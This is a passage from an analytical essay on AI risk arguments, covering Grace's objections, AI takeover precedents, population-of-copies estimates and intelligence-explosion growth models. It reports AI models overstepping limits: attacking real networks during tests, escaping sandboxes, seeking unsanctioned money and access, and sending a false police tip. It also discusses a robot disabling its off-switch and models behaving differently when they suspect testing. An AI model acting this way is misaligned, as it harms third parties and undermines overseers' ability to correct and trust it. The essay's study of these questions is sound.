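But some small errors are much worse than this one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a machine that must pass through a useful intermediate stage to reach its real goal, and then returns to an ordinary state for a long time. If the designers attach even a small reward to the intermediate stage, the machine may do best by staying there forever, like a miser who saves for a comfortable retirement and then never spends anything. So we can't judge how much harm an error will do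 from its size alone. Grace herself makes an exception for a machine that only pretends to share our values during training, because its real values could be almost anything.

Her other suggestion is that machines with short-term goals have little reason to seize power. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time raising money for better chess lessons. Similarly, suppose Russell's coffee robot fetches one coffee a day, and there is a 1% chance each night that its owner switches it off for good. It could disable the switch, but that would take the whole first day. Over *n* days, it would fetch an average of 100 × (1 − 0.99^*n*) coffees if it left the switch alone, and *n* − 1 if it disabled it.

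| Days the robot cares about | Coffees if it leaves the switch alone | Coffees if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 9 |
| 30 | 26 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 999 |

Disabling the switch becomes worthwhile for the robot once it plans about 15 days ahead. A robot that considers only today is safe in this respect, but a goal can cause trouble without stretching over centuries, and customers will want machines that can manage a month-long project. Such a machine would still have no reason to plan for the distant future, so Grace's point is a stronger objection to the claim that machines would try to take over the world than to the claim that they would resist correction.

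### What AI systems have done on real networks

Several incidents in 2026 show how capable agents behave when a task conflicts with other people's interests. In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. OpenAI disclosed similar incidents.

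At first Anthropic largely accepted the explanation in the models' written reasoning that they were attacking simulated targets. By September it had studied the cases more closely and instead concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, by explaining away good evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness, by continuing the task although people might get hurt. When researchers reran parts of the worst incident, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, stopped only after they gave it unmistakable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated that anything this serious might happen.

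However, the models did not pursue any goal beyond the exercise, work with other agents or try to hide what they had done. Mythos 5 did look for money and access that nobody had given it, because it needed them for the task. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, in pursuit of a goal that people had set.

Such severe cases seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found only four incidents of this severity, though a search can miss incidents, as its first one did. The behaviour is much more common under some conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations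 in 9 of 43 runs.

Milder misbehaviour has also occurred outside cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got round restrictions on real websites or submitted forms it shouldn't have. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. In one case a small model sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged the impact of the cases it had found to be minimal, but it cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

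These incidents resemble Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot more than a machine trying to rule the world. The models did what somebody had asked, but harmed people whose interests the task left out. The incidents are evidence against the hope that machines will have no harmful aims as long as nobody gives them any, but only weak evidence about whether a much more capable system would develop large ambitions of its own.

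### Is training solving the problem?

Newer models do better in Anthropic's tests. One test puts a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that it isn't allowed to leave. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Its successor Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also found that, in a simulated repeat of the worst cybersecurity incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two models released between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 were willing to do so about 30% of the time.

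*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring caught the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses. At that rate, a model that gives ten million responses a day could still do this almost a thousand times a day, though most cases would probably be trivial.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) gives some reason to think that a model can learn good values as well as good habits. The researchers trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas, although advising someone else is quite a different task. Training on documents about how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. But when the researchers trained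 models directly on cases like those in the test, the models did better on the test and no better on separate audits, so the test scores alone would have made both methods look effective.

This supports Grace's view that machines can learn values close to ours from examples, if the examples teach the right lesson. But Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model might behave well in every situation its developers anticipated but badly in some others, much as Mythos 5 did.

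It is also hard to know how far to trust the tests, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the fall from 39% to 3.1% is partly due to its suspicion. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged it very unlikely that its models had severe, unnoticed misalignment that showed up in all situations. But it said this judgment was limited by the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

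Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In the simulated repeat of the cybersecurity incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 had stated the same thing during the original incident, when its surroundings were real. A model might therefore do harm in a simulation that it would not do in reality, or behave well in a test only because it thinks somebody is watching. To find out how it would act in reality, researchers would need to see what it does when it is confident that the consequences are real, which is hard to arrange without putting people at risk.

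## Whether greater ability brings greater power

A machine with harmful aims can do only as much harm as its power allows, and plenty of clever people have very little power. Step 3 of the argument is that a large enough lead in capability tends to turn into power. Grace finds several gaps in this step, and the largest is about how humans became powerful.

### Where human power comes from

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the intelligence behind Bob's comforts belonged to other people, who shared and saved their discoveries over thousands of years. Bob also has banks and the internet to help him deal with strangers, whereas Alice might have only an occasional meeting of several tribes.

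If this is right, a machine as clever as one person would gain almost nothing from its cleverness alone. Like Bob, it would need knowledge and a position in society that lets it use that knowledge. A machine can get much of the knowledge by reading the internet, and Grace guesses that AI systems will be better at this than people are. The position depends on other people, and an AI system that can't own property and whose earnings go to its owner starts well behind Bob.

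Even within one society, intelligence seems to bring only a modest advantage, well short of domination. Grace cites estimates that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, does not run any major institutions.

Clever people's incomes are weak evidence about machines, because someone with an IQ of 130 can't think a thousand times faster than other people or be in a million places at once. Grace replies that people differ more than we might suppose. In chess, the gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 rating points, which may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random. The evidence is also weak because many clever people don't want power, so their incomes don't show how much they could get if they tried.

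Grace's example of the Manhattan Project is better. It took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on the project. Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than a person to produce better weapons than a project of that size. Most of those people built and ran factories, which even a perfect physicist would have needed.

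She makes an exception for work that depends on a few very talented people. If the best mathematicians can solve problems only up to level 9 on some scale of difficulty, that is also humanity's limit, so the first machine to solve a level 10 problem would overtake both at once. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which specialists had been unable to settle since 2002, is close to a real example.

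### Cats, emus and castaways

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his website Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave examples of intelligent beings that can't get their way. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, couldn't have used his intelligence to make an unwilling cat get into its carrier. Albert Einstein was strong enough to grab his cat, but he would have been relying on force, and a cat can fight back effectively. Cegłowski thought an AI would be in a similar position to Hawking, since it would begin without a body and would have to persuade people to do things.

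MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from an AI safety research institute, points out that an internet connection is enough to trade shares, rent computers and hire people. An AI that needed a cat in a carrier could pay somebody to catch it, and Hawking could have asked an assistant. People are also easier to persuade than cats, because they understand language and can follow an argument. This seems a good answer to both examples, as long as the AI has money or something else to offer.

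Cegłowski's next example was the "Emu War" of 1932, in which the Australian army tried to kill emus that were eating farmers' wheat. The emus scattered whenever the shooting started, and the army gave up. MIRI replies that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. The later history of the emus supports this. A few soldiers with two machine guns reported killing fewer than 1,000 birds out of some 20,000, but when the government offered bounties, hunters claimed about 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. The hunters weren't cleverer than the soldiers, but there were more of them, and they had a reason to keep going.

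Cegłowski also described a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who spent his time lying around playing *World of Warcraft*. The example raises a doubt about motivation. MIRI answers that companies have good commercial reasons to build machines that solve many practical problems, but no similar reason to build one that only plays games.

His last example supports Grace. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, he said, they would need centuries to make microchips again. Their ability to make chips depends on mines, factories and suppliers, as well as on what they know.

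### Testing the second species argument

The second species argument starts from the premise that superior cognitive and coordination abilities made humans dominant. Alice and the stranded designers show that such abilities can take a very long time to produce power. People with brains much like ours have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, and for most of that time they were fairly scarce animals with stone tools. But no other animal built up a comparable stock of knowledge over the same period. So the abilities were necessary, and the premise is true as a claim about the long run.

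Grace also observes that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them, which shows that superior intelligence doesn't always bring control. However, elephants pass on little knowledge to their young compared with people, and they have no use for gnats. Humans don't rule gnats either, but they can drain the marsh where gnats breed, and that kind of dominance is enough for the argument.

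The comparison also suggests that a conflict of interest can matter more than the gap in ability. Elephants are much closer to us in intelligence than gnats are, but people have done far more harm to elephants because they have ivory and live on land that people want to farm.

A group that was better than humans at learning, passing on what it learned and working together would probably come to dominate them eventually, if it was free to act for itself. AI systems might need much less time to do this than humans did, because they start with what humans already know. But they would start out owned by humans who could switch them off, a disadvantage that early humans didn't have.

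Grace thinks that people who worry about AI often combine two different ideas. One is that whoever has more power today will have an even larger share tomorrow. The other is that whoever has more intelligence will gain power, even from someone who starts with more of everything else. The first idea favours humans at present. Only the second favours machines, and Grace knows of no general reason to believe it.

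### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build a general account of AI from doubts like these. They expect AI to change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that humans have always gained it from technology. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but technology lets them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such technology, so they think an AI system should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own.

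The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related point in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). If being intelligent just means being good at getting what you want in many areas of life, then nobody has ever been more intelligent than Stalin. Some of Stalin's best engineers designed aircraft for him while they were prisoners. Their far greater engineering skill gave him a reason to keep them alive but gave them no power over him. Wiener's clever Greek slaves directed their masters in practice, but the engineers' case shows that more skilled captives don't always do so.

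Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines will get far ahead of people at most tasks. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limits on performance: how much a person can compute, as in chess; the task itself, as in writing; and what anyone knows, as in medical research. More computing power removes only the first kind, and Narayanan claims that "most tasks aren't like chess". In the essay, he and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

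The evidence since then is mixed. By the summer of 2026, the best forecasting programs had only matched professional forecasters. But diagnosis turned out to be more like chess, where programs far outplay people, than many doctors would have guessed, and so did mathematics.

Chess shows that giving people tools may not be enough for them to keep up with machines. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player had a computer to help, and for some years a good player with a program could beat the program alone. Programs then improved until the human partner had almost nothing to add. The need for speed can also leave people with tools behind. Grace notes that someone making a large financial decision loses little by reaching for a calculator, but that the delay matters more in brief, frequent tasks. People with tools might therefore keep up with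 machines in planning a new power station, but fall behind in defending a computer network against an attack that lasts minutes.

### How slowly people adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a new AI method, building products with it, and the slow process by which people and organisations adapt to those products. Electric motors did little for factories at first, because owners put them where the steam engine had been. The large gains came about forty years later, after firms had redesigned their buildings around many small motors. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, which produces text and images, when it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

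Radiology is the doubters' best-known example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. But Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reported that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising. American unemployment was still below 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared.

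In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reduce their view to the claim that there is a "long causal chain" between an increase in AI's capabilities and its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a model can't spend money from an account it can't access, however capable it becomes.

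However, Narayanan and Kapoor write that these limits "are (and should be)" external, so their claim is partly a recommendation. A company that gives an AI agent its bank details has removed one of the limits, and its competitors may feel they have to do the same. Slow adoption also shows only that people are slow to hand over power willingly. A model can break into a computer system whose owner hasn't adopted it, as the incidents of July 2026 showed.

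Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position in 2026. In October Narayanan defended the theory on Ezra Klein's podcast, in an episode called *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Their list of essays, *at a glance*, includes one from June on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers "and won't", and one from August that uses two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The August finding fits Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, in which the models were weakest at choosing what to try next. But the case studies can support only the claim that AI can't do this work yet, which is very different from claiming that it won't.

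### More code, but not much more software

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because AI is unusually strong at it and programmers adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't keep pace either.

We can roughly estimate what would produce such a gap. Suppose coding takes a fraction *p* of the time needed to release a piece of software, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast but leaves everything else alone. By Amdahl's law, releases then speed up by a factor of

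1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/2.8).

This equals 1.3 if *p* is about 36%. So the figures make sense if a little over a third of the work was coding, and the rest was deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to agree. Some of the extra code may also have been worth little.

"AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review" (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise. This result is more encouraging for AI, though the target also gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller changes.

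The bottleneck named in the second study's title matters for safety as well as for output. When people review code before using it, they slow the work down, but they also get a chance to catch mistakes or sabotage. A firm in a hurry could release software faster by having another AI system do the reviewing, but then no person would have checked the AI-written code. So some of the bottlenecks that now limit AI's power will last only as long as firms are willing to accept the delays they cause.

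### A population of copies

Grace's point about the Manhattan Project applies to one machine or a few. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, answered this kind of doubt in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argued that whoever trained the first AI system with human-level abilities could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Even if each copy were no cleverer than a person, together they would be numerous enough to rival a country. Grace herself says that the outcome probably depends on the total amount of thinking the machines can do, and that systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could take over.

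MIRI had made a similar reply to the example of the castaways. It suggested imagining a room full of computers as a crowd of Einsteins rather than one enormous Einstein. The owner can add another by copying a file, which is much faster than raising and educating a person. The other copies can quickly learn what one has learned. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, sees 100,000 in twenty years. MIRI estimated that Britain's National Health Service deals with that many people in under four hours, so a system that learned from a year of its records would see as many cases as one doctor would in about 50,000 years. This difference is enormous, even though records leave out much of what a doctor notices.

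How many workers would the copies amount to? Suppose a company has a million AI chips, each of which can run one copy of a system that does office work as well as a competent professional. Each copy works five times as fast as a person, and for 168 hours a week instead of 40. The number of equivalent workers is

1,000,000 × 1 × 5 × (168/40) = 21 million.

All of these figures are guesses. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others alone.

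| Assumption | Low | High | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 500,000 | 2 million | 10.5 million to 42 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 1 | 20 | 4.2 million to 84 million |
| Copies that each chip can run | 0.01 (100 chips per copy) | 10 | 210,000 to 210 million |

The number of copies per chip makes by far the most difference, because we know least about it. It depends on how much computing a human-level system would need, which nobody can know before building one. Running each copy faster also leaves less computing for other copies, so the high figures for speed and number of copies are unlikely to both be right.

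But a workforce of 21 million is useful only if it has work it can do without waiting. Suppose that a project, such as developing a new weapon, would take 10,000 people ten years. Some of that time is spent waiting for experiments, construction or permission, and the copies can't shorten it. Assume they can divide the rest of the work perfectly. The next table shows how long the project would take.

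| Share of the time that copies can't shorten | 210,000 workers | 21 million workers | 210 million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63 months | 60 months | 60 months |
| 10% | 17 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1% | 7 months | 1.3 months | 1.2 months |

With 21 million workers, cutting the share of the work that has to wait from a half to a hundredth shortens the project from five years to less than six weeks, while multiplying the workforce by ten barely shortens it. That share therefore matters more than the number of copies, and Karnofsky's critics can accept his figure of hundreds of millions of copies without accepting his conclusion.

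That share varies greatly between routes to power. Building an army takes years of manufacturing, while stealing money or secrets over a network may involve hardly any waiting. A machine that can pay people could also get the physical work done, though only at human speed.

A million copies would also be less varied than a million people. If one copy misjudges something, the rest probably will too, much like the voters who all copied one leader, so adding copies increases their output more than it improves their judgment. Shared aims might help them act together, since human conspiracies often fail when somebody changes sides. But copies don't automatically cooperate. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic studied, the models did not work with other agents.

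The two sides also disagree about how much copies could learn without acting in the world. Narayanan argues in his slides that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks developers could train a system entirely inside a data centre and still produce one that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling (Patel's interview with him, 2026). Mathematics and programming support Christiano's view, because a computer can check the answers, but in politics or war nobody can run the same situation a million times to see what works.

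Some people who disagree about when such machines will arrive agree that the machines will outnumber us. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed future AIs that would far exceed humans in numbers and brainpower. An important disagreement between them was about how well those AIs would treat people, which is a question about step 2.

### Small forces with local allies

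Kokotajlo's earlier *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) describes historical cases in which a small group took power from a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, but their technological lead was much smaller than the one Europeans would have by 1900. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with somewhat better technology and more cunning can sometimes conquer a large state.

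Historians give the Spaniards less credit for the conquest of the Aztecs. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall stressed that Cortés's local allies vastly outnumbered his own men. Many were from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. An unplanned smallpox epidemic killed a large part of the population, including the Aztec ruler who had driven the Spaniards out of the capital. We also hear more about expeditions that succeeded than about those that failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four reached Mexico.

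These criticisms weaken the idea that a few clever people can defeat an empire by themselves. The comparison is still worrying, because they suggest that a small force can do it by joining an existing conflict. The Tlaxcalans used Cortés against their enemies, as they intended, but ended up as subjects of the Spanish king. An AI system could offer similar help to a government that feared its rival or a company that was losing to a competitor, and could gain power over everyone without anyone intending to give it that power.

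An AI system would also need its allies more than Cortés did. The Aztecs could not reach the ports in Cuba and Spain that sent him men and supplies, whereas a data centre is in some country's territory and needs electricity, cooling and replacement parts. People could cut these off if they recognised the danger and agreed to act. Grace adds that humans have good reason to distrust AI systems, since humans can't easily tell what the systems value. The Tlaxcalans also had reasons to distrust Cortés, but they joined him after fighting him for weeks.

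## Whether AI could improve too fast for people to respond

American regulators limited lead in petrol in 1973, 48 years after Yandell Henderson's warning. Their rule still fitted the problem because leaded petrol had changed little in that time. AI changes much faster. If officials take three years to write a rule, it will apply to systems three years more advanced than the ones they studied. If progress became ten times as fast, that gap would equal 30 years of progress at today's pace.

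Faster AI progress would weaken some defences more than others, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* In computer security, AI can speed up both attack and defence, so defence might keep up. AI might also speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

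Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use I. J. Good's term "intelligence explosion" for AI-driven progress that fits years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a company can start using a better program almost immediately, while better chips may require factories that take years to build.

### A model of self-improvement

Economists have an equation for the growth of technology that also works for AI. Let *A* be the capability of AI systems and *E* the research effort that goes into improving them. Then

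d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^φ × *E*^λ,

where d*A*/d*t* is how fast capability grows and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. Economists usually assume that it is no more than 1, because researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, a team of fixed size improves AI by the same percentage every year. If φ is lower, the team's percentage gains shrink as it runs out of easy ideas.

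While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire them. If AI does all of it, and AI that is twice as capable does twice as much research, then *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(φ+λ),

where *c* is another constant. Each doubling of capability now takes 2^(1−φ−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

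| φ + λ | First doubling | Second | Fifth | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 4 years | 23 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 3 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as capable. When the sum is below 1, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When it is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three years and five months.

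Real growth would stop short of infinity, but the equation could still be accurate for the first thousandfold increase. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares the equation to exponential growth, which often describes the early stage of a process, well before some limit slows it.

### Are good ideas getting harder to find?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad argued that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not supported their assumptions about growth. One of his main reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s.

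This is a good reason to think φ is below 1, but an explosion requires only that φ + λ is above 1. Over the period Bloom and colleagues studied, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the number of transistors. If the chips had been doing the research, effort would have grown much faster than ideas got harder to find. The five-to-one ratio overstates the return on researchers' work alone, though, because Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort includes spending on equipment.

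When effort and technology both grow steadily, each doubling of effort brings λ/(1 − φ) doublings of technology. If φ is below 1, this ratio is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025) put the ratio for AI software between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of research. Chan and colleagues average their estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a φ of −0.01, so the sum is 1.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for software, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. About two months later, the same equation gives infinite capability, so it must stop being accurate fairly soon after the explosion begins, if not before.

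The estimates are also very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for the ratio extends below 1, in one case to 0.38. A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. But only the ratio can be estimated from steady growth, so if λ is 1, φ is probably higher than −0.01. Keeping the ratio the same makes λ + φ equal 1.28, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17.

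A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly during the years Ho and Whitfill studied. Some of the progress they credit to research may have come from more and faster chips, in which case the true ratio is lower. But most such estimates leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its initial training, and including them would raise the ratio. The evidence now leans towards a sum above 1, but not strongly enough to show that Thorstad is wrong.

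Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance. Chess ratings are a common example, but they use a logarithmic scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. Ord points out that the same progress is therefore linear in rating points and exponential in the odds of winning. Nobody has shown which kind of scale is right for intelligence in general.

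### Surroundings and organisations

François Chollet objected in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on its environment. He suggested that a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days at the bottom of the sea. People solve hard problems using language, books and tools that earlier people left them, so a cleverer brain would soon have to wait for its surroundings to improve. Chollet therefore expected intelligence to grow gradually, as science has.

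Chollet's argument is similar to Grace's point about Alice, the Stone Age genius, and it is a good objection to the idea that a machine could improve itself in isolation. But an AI system that does AI research works in a data centre with code, papers and computers, many of which it can use and improve. Chan and colleagues note that it can also test a change quickly and see whether it helped. In biology, even a brilliant machine might have to wait months for cells or patients to respond. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect AI to improve unevenly across fields than to expect slow improvement at AI research.

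In *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, Sebastian Benthall argued that many organisations are already more intelligent than any person at the things they are trying to do, and that they actively make themselves more so by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research. Yet no company has improved itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind. Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, had objected that organisations are less versatile than people and that their members' brains have to fit inside skulls. Benthall replied that versatility matters only for skills an organisation needs, and that organisations use warehouses full of computers as well as brains.

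The growth model suggests a better answer to Benthall. An ordinary company that becomes twice as good at research can't double its research staff just by being better, so *E* doesn't grow in proportion to *A*. If the researchers are programs, *E* could grow in proportion, because the company can copy them or make them run faster. Such a company would still be one of Benthall's self-improving organisations, but without the usual restraint on its growth.

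### Computing power and experiments

Benthall later argued, in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), that a machine can gain only so much from rewriting its program, because its performance also depends on its data and hardware. A shortage of either could hold back an explosion. Developers have trained AI largely on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of such text to grow too slowly to support even today's pace after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got round this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed.

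Hardware may be the bigger problem, since researchers need computers to test their ideas. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month, and then makes its software twice as efficient. Each experiment now needs half as much computing power, so the company can run 200. But researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in a large model. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the best models, the company can still run only 100, however many AI researchers it has.

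This could make the difference between an explosion and a slowdown. Suppose researchers and experiments are equally important, so that doubling the researchers alone multiplies effective research effort by only √2. If the number of experiments is fixed, the sum φ + λ becomes φ + λ/2. With the average estimates above, this is 0.69, and each doubling takes 24% longer than the last. Whitfill and Wu (2025) similarly found, from limited data, that an explosion driven by software alone isn't possible if experiments have to grow in this way. Nobody knows whether they do, but researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI might help them do it better.

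Experiments also take time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord calls the time from one AI system to the better one it helps to build the generation time, and shows that if this has some minimum, only a finite number of improvements can happen by any date, so capability can't become infinite. For example, suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last, and the generation time falls from a year to three months but no further. Growth would speed up from doubling every year to a sixteenfold increase every year and then stay at that rate, which would probably still worry regulators.

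In fields that need physical experiments, waiting for results would hold AI back much more. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers who test one idea at a time. More intelligent researchers choose better ideas, but each test takes as long. If one idea in ten works, a researcher with perfect judgment can go at most ten times as fast as one who chooses at random. In the simulations, even a researcher with perfect judgment needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one. A large population of AI researchers could test many ideas at once, which the simulations don't allow for. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work, and most AI research is digital.

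### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Epoch AI's staff had found that models tend to prefer their own work. Claude might also lead a lot of work without making the whole company much faster.

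The best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record of 174, above the earlier trend. The index can't show why models are improving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that only evidence from inside AI companies can show how much of the improvement is due to AI.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that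 other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

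If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Suppose that half of progress normally comes from better software and half from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its usual pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments are equally important in improving software, the pace of improvement rises only with the square root of researchers' speed, so researchers have to work nine times as fast. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find and settles on roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

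In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough to double progress. The answer also depends heavily on METR's measurement. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, the same steps give a speed-up of only about three times. Staff reports don't settle this, because people may overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's May survey (2026), respondents typically said that AI had made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about earlier research on such overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value.

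### Why a faster pace is not yet an explosion

Progress can speed up without feedback from AI. Epoch AI found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when AI was doing very little AI research. The likely cause was a new way of training models to reason through a problem before answering. Something similar could explain part of the latest acceleration, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025.

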